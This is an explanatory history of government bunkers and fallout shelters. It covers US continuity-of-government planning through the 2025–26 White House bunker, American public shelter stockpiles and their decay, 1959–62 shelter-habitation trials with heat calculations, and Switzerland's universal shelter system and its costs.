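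Secrecy caused trouble with Congress again. Byrd and Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, said nobody had told them about the plan. The White House responded with records showing that it had briefed two Senate officials on September 22, according to an account reproduced by Democracy Now!, a news program. Administration officials said the briefing had included a tour of one of the sites and that Byrd had declined a similar one. The two Senate officials replied that their briefing had not covered the executive branch's plans.

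### Planning for no warning

In the fall of 2002, two research institutes in Washington set up a private Continuity of Government Commission. Its first report, *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003), opens with an imagined attack half an hour before a new president takes the oath, when the leaders of all three branches are together. The commission unanimously recommended a constitutional amendment to fill mass vacancies in the House. In 2005, Congress settled for faster special elections and a smaller quorum.

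Bush issued a new continuity policy, National Security Presidential Directive 51, in May 2007. It required agencies to assume they would get no warning, whereas the plan for the Greenbrier had depended on days or weeks of rising tension. Agencies had to spread their leaders and staff across different places as part of their normal work, be fully operational at alternate sites within 12 hours, and be able to continue their essential functions for up to 30 days.

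Twelve hours may be soon enough to restart benefit payments or food inspections, but the September 11 attacks took only 77 minutes from the first crash to the last. In an attack that fast, commanders would still have to depend on whoever they could reach at once. Thirty days is about as long as Cheyenne Mountain could operate when it opened, and far shorter than the six-month war that planners had in mind in the 1980s.

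The directive was public, but its annexes were classified. Peter DeFazio, a member of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked to read them in 2007, and the White House refused. President Obama replaced the directive with a new one in 2016.

### A new bunker under the ballroom

Workers demolished the bunker that Cheney used, along with the rest of the East Wing, between October and December 2025 to make room for President Trump's ballroom. They are building a larger underground complex in its place. The public learned much of what it knows about the complex after the National Trust for Historic Preservation, a private group, sued in December 2025 to stop the project. Trump complained to reporters that the complex had become public because of "a stupid lawsuit", KIOS reported. He then read them a list of its features, including bomb shelters, a hospital and defenses against biological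 attack.

The government had its own reason to disclose the bunker, since national security was one of its main arguments for continuing to build. The lawsuit never stopped the underground work. According to the Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), a district judge halted most construction above ground on March 31, 2026, but let work on the military installation below continue. An appeals court suspended that order in April and upheld it in August. On August 31 the Supreme Court allowed all the work to go on for now, apparently by five votes to four. It held that the Trust probably had no right to sue but did not decide whether the project is legal, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court rules ballroom construction can continue* (2026). The heads of the CIA and the FBI had told the Court that delay could endanger national security. Johnson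 (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump's ballroom construction to continue*, reported that crews were working 20 hours a day and that Trump expected to finish in the summer of 2028.

The Secret Service told the courts that the underground rooms needed a slab and a building on top to protect them. This is plausible for drones or small missiles, which might explode against the upper structure. The slab and building would matter much less in a nuclear attack, because the blast could destroy the ballroom. Former officials also weakened the argument by revealing the bunker finished under Obama, which they said could withstand a nuclear blast, according to The Daily Beast's *Insiders Blow Up Trump's New Ballroom Excuse*. Leon Panetta, one of Obama's defense secretaries, confirmed on television that the bunker existed.

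No published figure separates the new bunker's cost from the ballroom's. The contractor's $600 million estimate covers both. The best clue to the bunker's cost is the $304 million that the contractor assigned to the Secret Service and the White House Military Office, though even that may be incomplete. *Ballroom, bunker, or boondoggle?* (McIntyre, 2026), published in June, includes a video of Senate Democrats explaining how they would oppose a further $1 billion for security at the site.

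## United States public fallout shelters and their stockpiles

The government built bunkers for its leaders, but for most other people it marked existing basements as fallout shelters. It adopted this policy in 1961, after a decade in which presidents and Congress rejected plans to build new shelters. Over the next few years it bought crackers, water drums and medical kits for tens of millions of people, but it never secured the money to replace these supplies.

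### The plans that cost too much

In 1951 the new Federal Civil Defense Administration asked Congress for $403 million, including $250 million to find, strengthen and build shelters in likely target cities. Congress approved $31.75 million. Blanchard (1986), in *American Civil Defense 1945*, a history published by FEMA, partly blames the agency's director, Millard Caldwell, who had said offhand that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion. The agency never meant to build deep blast shelters for everyone, but for years opponents quoted his figure as the price of a merely adequate program.

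The National Interest's *America's Nuclear War Survival Plan if Russia Attacked* (2018) describes a 1957–58 study that considered digging shelters 800 feet beneath every major American city, which people could reach by ramp within minutes. Planners hoped to save 86 percent of the population, at a cost of about half the country's gross domestic product.

In 1957 the civil defense agency proposed a $32 billion shelter system, and President Eisenhower had a committee under H. Rowan Gaither study the idea. The committee's report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Security Resources Panel, 1957), is usually called the Gaither Report. It recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters for the whole country, about $145 per American, and predicted that they would prevent nearly half the casualties in a nuclear war. It recommended only more research on blast shelters.

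The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* gives a slightly lower price, $22.5 billion. Leo Hoegh, the head of civil defense, argued at the meeting that shelters would help deter an attack by convincing the Soviet Union that the United States could survive one and would therefore retaliate. Eisenhower refused to pay for them because he wanted a balanced budget and was trying to ease tensions with the Soviet Union.

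Research in the late 1950s had shown that many large buildings already gave good protection against fallout. In May 1961 President Kennedy called civil defense "insurance" against an irrational attack or a miscalculation. During the Berlin crisis that summer, he asked for $207.6 million to survey, mark and stock such buildings. Congress approved a civil defense request in full for the first time since the Second World War, though the sum was less than 1 percent of what the Gaither committee had wanted.

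These shelters would do little for people close to an explosion. The Department of Defense's *DOD Fallout Shelter Prog NOV 1963* (1963) defended the choice of fallout shelters with an example in which an attack did no physical damage to 90 percent of the country's area, where 41 percent of the population lived. Its survival rates for the damaged areas imply that about 71 percent of all Americans would survive the blast. Fallout would then be the main danger to them.

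### The protection factor

A shelter's protection factor is the gamma radiation dose an unprotected person would receive outside divided by the dose inside. In a shelter with a protection factor of 40, people receive one-fortieth of the outdoor dose.

The government lowered its minimum protection factor for shelters as it came to rely on existing buildings. According to the General Accounting Office's *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971), the minimum was 5,000 in 1955–57, which requires an underground shelter beneath three feet of earth. It fell to 1,000 in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 40 in 1962, which the basement of a small two- or three-story building could meet if it had no exposed walls. A presidential advisory panel had suggested about 50, but surveyors sorted buildings into bands, and the nearest began at 40.

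In the earlier example of heavy fallout, a protection factor of 40 would cut the two-week dose from 3,400 roentgens to 85, which is unlikely to cause serious illness. If the fallout were ten times as heavy, someone in the same shelter would receive 850 roentgens and almost certainly die. A factor of 100 would reduce that dose to 340, which most people would survive. The lower standard made many more shelter spaces available, at the expense of safety where fallout was heaviest.

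Accepting less protective shelters was probably a good tradeoff. In a hypothetical attack that GAO cites, 46 percent of those who survived the direct effects would survive the fallout without shelter, compared with 90 percent in shelters with a protection factor of 15 and 97 percent in shelters with a factor of 40. GAO therefore wanted the government to also stock basements that gave less protection, in areas that had nothing better.

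To qualify as a public shelter, a building also had to hold at least 50 people, with ten square feet each. Owners received no payment for signing a license, and some refused to sign because they wanted the space for storage.

| Shelter places | November 1963 | June 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 110 million | 194.8 million | Almost 230 million |
| Licensed by the owner | 70 million | 127.8 million | No national count |
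| Stocked | 14 million | 103.4 million | Unknown |

The total of 194.8 million shelter places in 1970 was close to the country's population, but many were far from the people who would need them. Major cities had 2.5 places per resident, mostly in downtown office buildings, and the rest of the country had less than 0.4. The places were therefore concentrated where blast was most likely to kill the occupants. The civil defense office had no authority to build shelters elsewhere. It asked for $2.5 million for fiscal 1970 and $1.5 million for 1971 to test small payments to builders who included shelter space, but received nothing.

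### Ten thousand calories each

The food allowance was 10,000 calories per person, according to a description of the official film on shelter supplies on Atomic Theater, a website about civil defense films. The description also lists the contents of the various kits. The water allowance comes from the City of St. Paul's survival plan (1962).

| Supply | Amount | Per person per day over two weeks |
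|---|---|---|
| Food | 10,000 calories per person | 714 calories |
| Water | 3.5 gallons per person | One quart |
| Sanitation | Shared kit: toilet paper, sanitary napkins, disinfectant, hand cleaner, gloves and a toilet seat | – |
| Medicine | Shared kit: penicillin, aspirin, bandages and other first-aid items | – |
| Radiation meters | One set per shelter | – |

The film assumes an 11-day stay, which gives about 900 calories a day. Spread over the usual two weeks, the ration is about a third of what an adult normally eats. The City of St. Paul reasoned that healthy people could go without food for some time if they had water, but would need some food to cope with life in the shelter and prepare to leave it.

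The food was crackers, biscuits, bulgur wheat wafers, and lemon and cherry hard candy. Pruitt, writing for the History Channel's website, reports that companies including Nabisco and Kroger had made more than 20 billion crackers by 1964. One official boasted that bulgur had a shelf life of 3,000 years.

Each water drum held 17.5 gallons, enough for five people. The drums arrived empty, so someone had to fill 200 of them for a shelter of 1,000 people, each with about 146 pounds of water. As the drums emptied, occupants would fit them with plastic seats and use them as toilets.

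The stockpile was also smaller than the number of stocked places suggests. One person's two-week ration of 10,000 calories weighs about five pounds in dry crackers. *Civil Defense* (Staats 1977), a later GAO report, puts the whole purchase at about 165,000 tons of food and supplies, worth $122 million. Even if all of that had been food, it would have fed only 66 million people for two weeks. Divided among the 103 million stocked places, it would have lasted nine days at most, which fits GAO's finding that many stocked shelters were not stocked to capacity.

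### How the supplies decayed

Specialists knew that the food would need replacing. *Foods for Fallout Shelters. II. Food Storage, Packaging, and Surveillance* discusses sampling stored food periodically and replacing it, and estimates that well-packaged dehydrated foods should keep for five to ten years. Unground grain and beans keep for 20 to 50 years, but people in a basement without a stove could hardly cook them. According to *Time*, the crackers had a shelf life of about five years, so those bought between 1962 and 1964 were due for replacement by 1969.

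Congress lost interest well before then. In October 1963 a House subcommittee under Albert Thomas cut the civil defense request from $346.9 million to $87.8 million and barred spending any of it on continuing the shelter survey and stocking. Thomas thought stockpiling medical and survival supplies was a waste because the country already had drugstores everywhere. The final appropriation that year was $111.6 million. The number of stocked places kept rising, probably because communities were still distributing what the government had already bought. The Kansas Historical Society says that officials hurried out food kits during the Cuban missile crisis, and that many rotted in warehouses without reaching a shelter.

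By 1977 the government had stopped stocking shelters. Staats reported that most of the food had turned rancid but was still edible. The military's veterinary service had inspected selected shelters in fiscal 1975 and also found the food safe, though it tasted bad. Some medicines had lost their strength and needed replacing or relabeling, and some shelters listed as stocked contained nothing.

Some medical kits still contained phenobarbital, a sedative. The civil defense agency had told local directors to dispose of it before anyone stole it. There is no count of the kits thieves had opened.

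Staats's staff visited shelters and local offices. Eight Massachusetts communities had told the agency that their civil defense directors would inspect shelters during the year, but five of the directors said they did not do so routinely, and two of the other three kept no records of their inspections. In New York State, only one of four communities had an inventory comparing its supplies with the original amount, and that community was cutting its staff from eight people to three. These samples are too small to give a national failure rate.

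The visitors found crackers dated 1962 to 1964 and both full and empty water drums. The empty drums may have leaked or never been filled. At the former Boston Naval Shipyard, which was supposed to have supplies for more than 24,000 people, they found none. The city's civil defense director said that the Navy had been responsible for the supplies and had not told him when they were removed.

Getting rid of the food also cost money. Some of it went overseas as donations. New York City, where inspectors had found the crackers unfit to eat, agreed to pay to dispose of its supplies. Time reports their estimated value as $30 million, a quarter of the national purchase, which seems high even for a city with more than 10,000 shelters. The city missed some of the supplies, and in 2006 workers inspecting the Brooklyn Bridge found about 350,000 crackers, along with water drums and medical supplies.

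Under the government's new policy, communities would mark and stock shelters during a crisis, with food from grocery stores or homes. Yet its plans also called for people to use the nearest shelter if an attack came without a crisis first, when nobody would have time to stock anything. Staats called the reasoning "obviously inconsistent", and almost none of the communities his staff visited had a plan for crisis stocking. FEMA was still planning for it in 1983, when its *Guidance for development of an emergency fallout shelter stocking plan* replaced a 1978 version.

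### Why nobody replaced them

The radiation meters deteriorated much less. The government had distributed about $46 million worth of them by mid-1975 and paid the full cost of inspecting, repairing and calibrating them. When the Defense Supply Agency tested samples from around the country in fiscal 1974 and 1975, it rated their overall condition excellent. Meters are easier to maintain than food, since technicians can replace their batteries, but the meters also had a budget and people whose job was to check them.

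The federal government chose and bought the food for public fallout shelters, then gave it to the communities, but the buildings where it was stored belonged to someone else. Local directors were supposed to inspect the food, but they would only have learned that they needed new supplies, which the federal government no longer bought. Federal responsibility for civil defense passed from one agency to another in 1958, 1961, 1964, 1972 and 1979.

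Congress was most willing to fund civil defense during a crisis. It approved everything Kennedy asked for in 1961, but only 17 percent of his request for the following year. Over fiscal 1962 to 1970, presidents requested $2.26 billion for civil defense and received $979 million. Crisis funding can pay for the initial supplies in one large sum, but replacing them takes a smaller sum every year, including years without a crisis.

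The decay of the supplies did not reduce the protection from radiation, which came from the shelters' concrete. Most people can survive two weeks on rancid crackers, or with no food at all. Empty water drums and missing signs were more dangerous than spoiled food. In Massachusetts, for example, only a third of the identified shelters were marked, so people might not have found the others in time.

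### What rotation would have cost

No published estimate covers the cost of keeping the stockpile fresh, but the GAO reports allow a rough one. Replacing all $122 million worth of supplies every five years would have cost about $24 million a year. This figure overstates the cost of materials, since drums and toilet seats last longer than crackers, but it leaves out transport and disposal. Inspection would have cost much less. About 111,000 shelters had radiation kits in 1970. If an inspector could visit four a day for 200 days a year, 140 inspectors could have seen them all annually for perhaps $2 million.

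Altogether, rotation might have cost around $30 million a year in early-1960s prices, or about $320 million in 2025 dollars. Food that lasted ten years would have roughly halved the annual cost. A full two-week ration for all 103 million stocked places would have raised it to around $45 million.

The civil defense office could not have found $30 million a year in its budget, which was only $70.6 million in fiscal 1970 and also had to cover warning systems, training and grants to states. The same amount would have been about 0.04 percent of that year's appropriation for the Defense Department, the office's parent agency. Over the 30 years from 1961 to the end of the Soviet Union, the total would have been about $900 million before inflation, roughly seven times what the government originally paid for the supplies.

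## Experiments on living in shelters

The American government stocked public shelters on the assumption that people could live in a crowded basement for two weeks on crackers and a quart of water a day. From 1959 it paid researchers to test this by shutting volunteers in shelters. Most of the volunteers coped well, and they complained more about washing than about each other. The trials also drew attention to the danger of heat from the occupants' own bodies, which better leadership could do little to reduce.

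### Who went in

The Naval Radiological Defense Laboratory ran an early trial in a shelter for 100 men at Camp Parks, California, from December 3 to 17, 1959, and a five-day trial in July 1960. The same winter, Vernon (1959) reported on 14-day stays in family shelters in *A Pilot Feasibility Study of Fallout Shelters for Families*. He warned against treating 14 days as the time people would need to stay inside, since this would vary by shelter.

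The American Institute for Research built a mock shelter inside a larger room in Pittsburgh, with one-way screens for observers. Altman, Smith and colleagues put four groups of 30 people in it, three for a week and one for two weeks (*Psychological and Social Adjustment in a Simulated Shelter*, 1960). They paid each participant and turned away only about 1 percent of candidates for psychiatric reasons. Participants were aged 7 to 72, but none had a serious medical problem, and the researchers had trouble recruiting employed men over 25.

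The Navy screened volunteers far more strictly for its trials at Bethesda, Maryland, in early 1962, because it mainly wanted to test the shelter's equipment. *Studies of the Bureau of Yards and Docks Protective Shelter* (Ramskill, Bogardus and colleagues, 1962) describes a two-day rehearsal and then a two-week trial with 96 new recruits and a few staff. The Navy approached 400 recruits, and 283 volunteered. Examiners rejected men with a history of fighting, drinking, hot-rodding or conflict with parents and teachers. Of the first 150 they saw, 62 failed or withdrew. Those who went in had a median age of 19.

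| | Camp Parks, December 1959 | Pittsburgh, 1960 | Bethesda, February 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | Up to 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Length | Two weeks | One week, or two for one group | Two weeks |
| Floor space per person | 12 square feet | 8 square feet | 12 square feet |
| Air space per person | 117 cubic feet | 58 cubic feet | 100 cubic feet |
| Bunks | One each | One each | One for every two men |

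Altman and colleagues also summarize a five-day trial by West Germany's civil defense agency in a shelter with bunks for only a third of the occupants. All the participants were healthy males between 16 and 47, and discipline was strict, but they still jammed the doorway at every change of sleeping shift. The organizers also had great difficulty shielding the sleepers from the noise of the day room. The Swiss exercise in Lucerne in 1987 was much larger, but it tested setting up shelters rather than living in them.

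### Two weeks inside

Crowding mattered less than the Pittsburgh researchers had expected. They had planned to compare shelters of different sizes but dropped this after weekend tests, because even the smallest seemed adequate. Participants often said that the walls had closed in on them at first and then "started to grow", usually within an hour. For the last 20 hours of the two-week stay, the researchers raised the number of occupants to 41, which left each person less than six square feet. The newcomers thought they could easily have stood it for two or three days, and for two weeks if they had to.

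When Altman and colleagues asked participants to rate 21 sources of discomfort, lack of water came first, because people wanted it for washing, not drinking. Heat and humidity came second, followed by lack of exercise and crowding. Participants were divided over the behavior of other people, which 33 put among the five things that bothered them least but 17 called their biggest problem, more than chose anything else.

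Food ranked only ninth in Pittsburgh, where people ate ordinary groceries, but it was among the leading complaints at Bethesda, where the recruits ate mostly crackers and soup. The recruits consumed about 1,430 calories a day for the first eight days and lost an average of five pounds. The researchers then issued more crackers, which raised their intake to about 1,800 calories a day, and the men lost only another 0.4 pounds.

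That was more than twice the 714 calories a day in the public stockpile, so the trial did not test what most Americans would have eaten. If people on the public ration had burned about 2,040 calories a day, as the recruits did, they would have fallen short by roughly 18,600 calories over two weeks, the energy in about five pounds of fat. They would probably have lost a few pounds of water as well. A healthy adult can survive that, but would be in worse condition for the work of rebuilding.

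The main illnesses at Bethesda were colds and other infections of the nose and throat. Eighteen recruits reported sick the day before they entered the shelter, nearly all with cold symptoms. Ramskill and colleagues suspected that cigarettes made the infections worse, since the men could smoke as much as they liked and the air held about ten times as much smoke and dust as normal air.

Few of the recruits complained about sleep, although the noise never fell far below that of a vacuum cleaner and each man shared his bunk with another. The researchers attributed this partly to the men's youth. In Pittsburgh's mixed groups, older people who wanted to sleep argued with teenagers who wanted to talk, sing and play games past midnight.

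The recruits did not officially know how long they would be inside, only that the whole assignment would last no more than 30 days. But the staff put a radioactive source in the entrance each day to imitate decaying fallout, and on the fourth day the men plotted their radiation readings and worked out that they had about ten days to go. Morale then fell, reaching its lowest point on the seventh day, when the shelter was hot and humid. It recovered after the staff increased the ventilation. Chewing gum and evenings of skits also helped. The commander punished small offenses with 30 push-ups in front of the group, and the researchers mention no violence except one brief fist fight.

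### A leader removed on the sixth day

The worst breakdown in the Pittsburgh study happened to a leader. The first group had no appointed manager, and its shelter was deliberately kept hot. An unemployed youth director, whom the researchers call Mr. Black, took charge. He hardly slept for three nights. After a simulated radio broadcast described the symptoms of radiation sickness, he telephoned the staff to say he had it. He kept a large screwdriver hidden in his bunk. On the fifth night, one member of the group passed two notes under the door begging the staff to remove him for the children's safety.

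Some of the occupants were preparing to restrain him, but the project director called him out of the shelter the next morning. Within hours he seemed to be back to normal, and the group's morale rose. In a real shelter nobody could have called him out, and the occupants would have had to restrain him or live with him.

A young Air Force veteran led another group without serious trouble, though he exaggerated his war record to gain respect and let a professional gambler win all the other players' money. Professional civil defense instructors ran the remaining two groups, which had less conflict, learned more about civil defense and left with a better opinion of shelters than the groups that had to find their own leaders.

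This is weak evidence for training shelter managers. Altman and colleagues acknowledge that people in one shelter influence each other so much that the results are closer to case studies than to a rigorous experiment. With only two groups of each kind, one person like Mr. Black could account for much of the difference.

Very few people left early. At Bethesda, the food records cover all 96 recruits to the end. During a weekend rehearsal in Pittsburgh, a 21-year-old man left after midnight, telling the staff by telephone that it was too hot, but he later volunteered for another study. In the main groups, the wish to leave grew steadily from the first day but did not become overwhelming within two weeks.

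### Why heat sets the limit

A person at rest gives off about as much heat as a 100-watt light bulb. Ramskill and colleagues calculated 85 kilocalories an hour, or 99 watts, from the carbon dioxide the recruits breathed out. A hundred people therefore give off about 10 kilowatts, day and night. The normal electrical equipment at Bethesda added another 2.6 kilowatts.

The heat can escape into the surrounding soil or leave with the stale air. Both worked well at Bethesda in winter. The incoming air was between 12 and 55°F, and at a low rate of ventilation the soil absorbed about half the heat. The shelter had no heating, but the staff kept it between 70 and 80°F by adjusting the airflow.

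Summer is harder. Suppose that 100 people have been in a shelter long enough for the walls to warm up and stop absorbing heat. The air passing through must then carry away all 10 kilowatts. If $Q$ is the heat output in kilowatts and $m$ is the mass of air in kilograms per second, each kilogram of air gains

$$\Delta h = \frac{Q}{m}$$

kilojoules, partly as warmth and partly as moisture from breath and sweat. Civil defense guidance in 1959 called for at least 3 cubic feet of fresh air per person per minute, which for 100 people is about 0.165 kilograms per second. Each kilogram therefore gains about 61 kilojoules. On a pleasant summer day of 77°F and 50 percent humidity, the incoming air already holds about 50 kilojoules per kilogram, measured from dry air at freezing point. It leaves with 111, which is the heat content of saturated air at 90°F. If it leaves any drier than that, it has to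 be hotter.

Engineers of the time combined heat and humidity into an "effective temperature", the temperature of saturated air that would feel equally hot. The recommended maximum for shelters was 85°F, so this shelter would be five degrees over the limit on a day when people outside were comfortable. If the soil still took half the heat, the air would leave at 79°F, which is why the same shelter can be tolerable in one season or place and dangerous in another.

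| Purpose | Fresh air needed per person, cubic feet per minute |
|---|---|
| Keep carbon dioxide below 1 percent | About 1 |
| Stay at 85°F effective temperature, 77°F and 50 percent humidity outside | About 4 |
| Stay at 85°F effective temperature, 90°F and 60 percent humidity outside | More than 10 |

A fan that supplies plenty of air for breathing can therefore be much too small for cooling, and the occupants would be in danger from heat with most of their food still uneaten. The Navy's engineers reached a similar conclusion for a trial they planned for August 1962, and asked for 1,000 cubic feet of air a minute for 100 men, with air conditioning on standby.

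Stale air is the first problem to arise only if the shelter is completely sealed. In the two-day trial at Bethesda, carbon dioxide reached 2.2 percent after less than five hours without ventilation.

Heat would also have used up the drinking water. When the air is nearly as warm as the skin, the body can lose heat only by evaporating sweat, and losing 99 watts this way takes about 3.7 quarts of water a day. Public shelters stocked one quart per person per day, less than the 1.5 quarts that the recruits at Bethesda each drank daily in a cool shelter.

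In one weekend trial in Pittsburgh, the effective temperature reached 83°F at the exhaust and was up to three degrees higher at head height. Men took off their shirts, and many people reported headaches, nausea or trouble concentrating. Several said afterwards that they could not have stood it for even a few days. Altman and colleagues kept the later groups somewhat cooler. The occupants' diaries suggest that most could have tolerated more heat, but the observers thought that another two or three degrees would have made some ask to leave. The researchers concluded that many people might reach their physical limits before the group broke down socially.

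All this assumes that the fans keep running. In the two-day trial at Bethesda, the diesel generator failed after about 12 hours. In the two-week trial, it overheated and leaked, and outside mechanics repaired it. The naval base supplied the power for two-thirds of that trial. On the last day, 40 men took turns cranking a hand blower. They could not keep up the pace for two minutes each, so the staff cut the turns to one minute, and after two hours the blower was coming apart. On a pleasant summer day, in a shelter with warm walls, the blower's rated flow of 200 cubic feet a minute would give saturated air at 98°F, which would kill people.

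Engineers could study heat in shelters without shutting anyone inside. The Navy considered a preliminary test with electric heaters in place of men, and *Final Report Summarizing Simulated Occupancy Shelter Tests* covers the tests with simulated occupants that the University of Florida ran between 1962 and 1964.

### What volunteers could not show

The researchers acknowledged the limits of their work. Altman and colleagues wrote that their participants knew the experiment was not "the real thing" and mostly sympathized with civil defense. They also noted that volunteers could go home and rest, whereas survivors would emerge needing strength to cope with a damaged country. Ramskill and colleagues thought it inappropriate to apply their findings about management to civil defense in general, because they had picked the men carefully and kept them busy with tests.

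The Navy made its trial more realistic by offering the recruits no reward and not officially telling them when it would end. According to Ramskill and colleagues, no earlier published study had done either. But someone had told the recruits unofficially that the trial would last two weeks. Staff also watched them on closed-circuit television around the clock, and no recruit had reason to think that his family was dead.

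These weaknesses matter much more for the findings about behavior than for those about heat. A frightened person gives off at least as much heat as a calm one, so the heat calculation would hold in a real attack, but nobody knows whether people would still have put on skits. The trials also left out babies, sick people and the very old, who are less able to stand heat and would have been among the occupants of a real basement.

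Later research tried to close some of these gaps. *Shelter Occupancy Studies at the University of Georgia* (Hammes and Ahearn, 1966) reports on the university's studies for the Office of Civil Defense, which were still under way that year. *An Experimental Analysis of Selected Problems of Large-Shelter Management* (Hale, Meagley and colleagues, 1966) addresses life in small shelters under stress. But no experimenter could ethically have made volunteers believe that a war had started.

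The trials at Camp Parks, Pittsburgh and Bethesda also ended after two weeks at most, so they provide little evidence about the six-month war planners had in mind in the 1980s. Mars-500 is a better guide. Six men lived in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, until November 2011. They were carefully selected and had far more room than anyone in a fallout shelter. Over the months they moved less and rested more, and most developed problems with sleep or alertness. One reported symptoms of depression nearly every week, and two accounted for most of the conflicts the crew reported.

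## Switzerland's shelter place for every resident

In 1963, while Congress was cutting the budget for American fallout shelters, Switzerland required shelters in its building law. Swiss officials worried about fallout from attacks on neighboring countries, as WLRN's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers* (2026) explains. The Swiss had no nuclear weapons and did not expect a direct hit. Switzerland now has about one shelter place for every resident. Sweden and Finland came closest in an earlier comparison by Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, with places for about 81 and 70 percent of their people.

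### A duty on builders

Swiss men voted in May 1959 to put civil defense in the constitution, with 62.3 percent in favor, according to the online magazine Newly Swissed. A saying at the time was that neutrality would not protect anyone from radioactivity. The 1963 law made builders responsible for much of the work.

The duty still works in much the same way, though the details have changed. If a municipality has too few shelter places, anyone who builds housing there must also build, equip and maintain a shelter. If it already has enough, or a shelter is impractical, the builder pays a fee for each missing place. The cantons, Switzerland's 26 states, collect the fees and use them mainly for public shelters and for renovating old ones. The duty to build normally starts at 38 rooms, which corresponds to 25 places, so someone who builds a single house usually pays the fee instead.

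The Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS in German) oversees the system. Its planning document *Konzept Schutzbauten* (2023) reports about 9.3 million places in 370,000 shelters in 2022, enough for 107 percent of Switzerland's 8.7 million residents at the time. Five cantons fell short, with coverage between 84 and 99 percent. Regions with many holiday homes tend to have a surplus, while those with many old buildings and little new construction have too few places.

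The national surplus of shelter places is shrinking. Coverage was 114 percent in 2006, but the population has now passed nine million, so 9.3 million places would cover just over 100 percent. The canton of Bern had 46,267 shelters with 1,084,136 places at the end of 2024, according to its *Kennzahlen 2024 Bevölkerungsschutz*. It closed 171 shelters that year and approved 47 new ones, although new shelters are usually larger.

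A shelter place is supposed to be within 30 minutes' walk of home, or 60 in difficult terrain, but BABS acknowledges that some are farther away. A Soviet missile could have reached Switzerland in less than half an hour. The plan therefore depended on people moving before an attack, as the American plan for Congress did.

### What is in the basement

Most Swiss shelters are reinforced concrete rooms under houses and apartment blocks, each built for five to 50 people. There are also around 5,000 public shelters, according to *Switzerland trying to keep nuclear shelters up and running* (de Thier, 2026). The standard floor space is one square meter per person, about the same as in American public shelters.

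Swiss shelters have to withstand more than American ones did. They must protect people from a nuclear explosion at the distance where its overpressure has dropped to about 1 bar (14.5 psi), from near misses by conventional bombs, and from chemical and biological agents. Cheyenne Mountain could take about 40 times as much pressure, but the 1-bar rating still makes a large difference to people near a target. By the approximation used for Cheyenne Mountain, a one-megaton explosion on the ground produces 14.5 psi about 1.5 miles away and 5 psi, enough to wreck an ordinary house, about 2.6 miles away. The area where the blast exceeds the shelter's rating is therefore about a third of the area where it wrecks houses.

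One shelter at the University of Bern has a door a foot thick. A foot of concrete reduces fallout radiation to about a thirtieth, and the building above and the surrounding soil reduce it further. If the building collapses over the entrance, people can leave through an escape tunnel or emergency exit.

According to BABS's *Shelters for the population*, outside air passes through a blast valve and a coarse filter to a blower, which can push it through a gas filter before it enters the room. Stale air leaves through another valve that keeps the pressure slightly higher inside than outside, so that air leaks out rather than in. People can crank the blowers by hand during a power cut, and the smallest model, for shelters with up to seven places, has no motor.

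That model supplies about 20 cubic meters of filtered air an hour, or 1.7 cubic feet a minute for each of seven people. This is enough to keep carbon dioxide below 1 percent, but less than half of what is needed, by the American heat calculation, on a mild summer day once the walls have warmed up. A small shelter has more wall per person to absorb heat, so the heat would take longer to become dangerous.

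BABS says people could technically stay for weeks, but it now plans for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days. Residents bring their own supplies, and the government advises every household to keep a week's food and nine liters of water per person. Switzerland has no national stockpile, so it avoids the American problem of stored food going rancid, but households that ignore the advice may арrive without food or water. Cooking on gas or alcohol stoves is forbidden in the shelter because it uses up oxygen and could start a fire.

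In peacetime, owners use their shelters as wine cellars, saunas, playrooms or storage. They may not alter the shell, doors or ventilation without permission, and they must be able to clear the room and set up bunks and dry toilets within five days. The law has required this equipment only since 1987. After the Cold War, planners expected several years' warning of any conflict, so owners of older shelters did not have to buy the bunks and toilets unless the government ordered them to.

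### What owners and the state pay

On January 1, 2026, the fee for each shelter place a builder doesn't provide rose from between 400 and 800 Swiss francs to 1,400 francs, about $1,740. Under the old fee, builders who were allowed to pay spent less than those who had to build. VBS's *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the Swiss defense ministry's explanation of the change, gives 1,400 francs as the average extra cost of a shelter place compared with an ordinary cellar of the same size. Engineers calculated this for shelters with 25 to 200 places, and smaller shelters cost more per place. The homeowners' association wanted a range of 465 to 930 francs.

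The total cost since the 1960s is uncertain. A 1984 press release quoted in Swissinfo's *Civil protection celebrates half century* put annual spending at half a billion francs, but a BABS spokesman called any overall figure "pure speculation". *Swiss review nuclear protection* (Conradi, Reuters, July 1986) gave the same half billion as the annual average over 20 years, which would total 10 billion francs. As a rough check, building 9.3 million places today at 1,400 francs each would cost 13 billion francs. The two totals are of the same order of magnitude, though francs bought more then and the 10 billion may include command posts and hospitals.

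In Swissinfo's *Truth or tale*, Daniel Jordi, the vice director of BABS, spreads the 1,400 francs over six decades, which comes to about 23 francs a year before the cost of renewal. The concrete should last 80 to 100 years, but most of the equipment lasts about 40, and much of it is already that old. Under the new rules, if an inspector finds that a shelter is 40 years old, its ventilation, filters, bunks and toilets must be replaced within five years unless they already have been. The heavy doors can stay because they age about as slowly as the walls, but they need new rubber seals.

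Critics objected to replacing equipment that still looked intact. VBS answered that a visual inspection can't show whether a sealed gas filter still works, and that running a blower for a few minutes doesn't prove it would keep running in an emergency. It also expects replacing whole systems to be cheaper than tracking and repairing individual parts.

| Purpose | Swiss francs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
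| One new shelter place, extra cost or fee | 1,400 | Builder |
| Fee for a building with 25 missing places | 35,000 | Builder |
| Money in the cantons' fee funds, end of 2022 | 880 million | Builders, through past fees |
| Renewing about 200 command posts and civil defense bases | 220 million over 15 years | Federal government |

The 880 million francs comes to about 95 francs for each existing place, and it also has to pay for new public shelters. Many who commented on the new rules doubted that the money would be enough. VBS replied that everyone had known the shelters were getting old, yet many cantons had charged less than the maximum fee and some had spent the money on other things. BABS has no reliable figures on the shelters' age and condition, so it cannot estimate the national cost of renewal with any confidence. For the same reason, the 107 percent coverage figure includes places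 that are not known to work.

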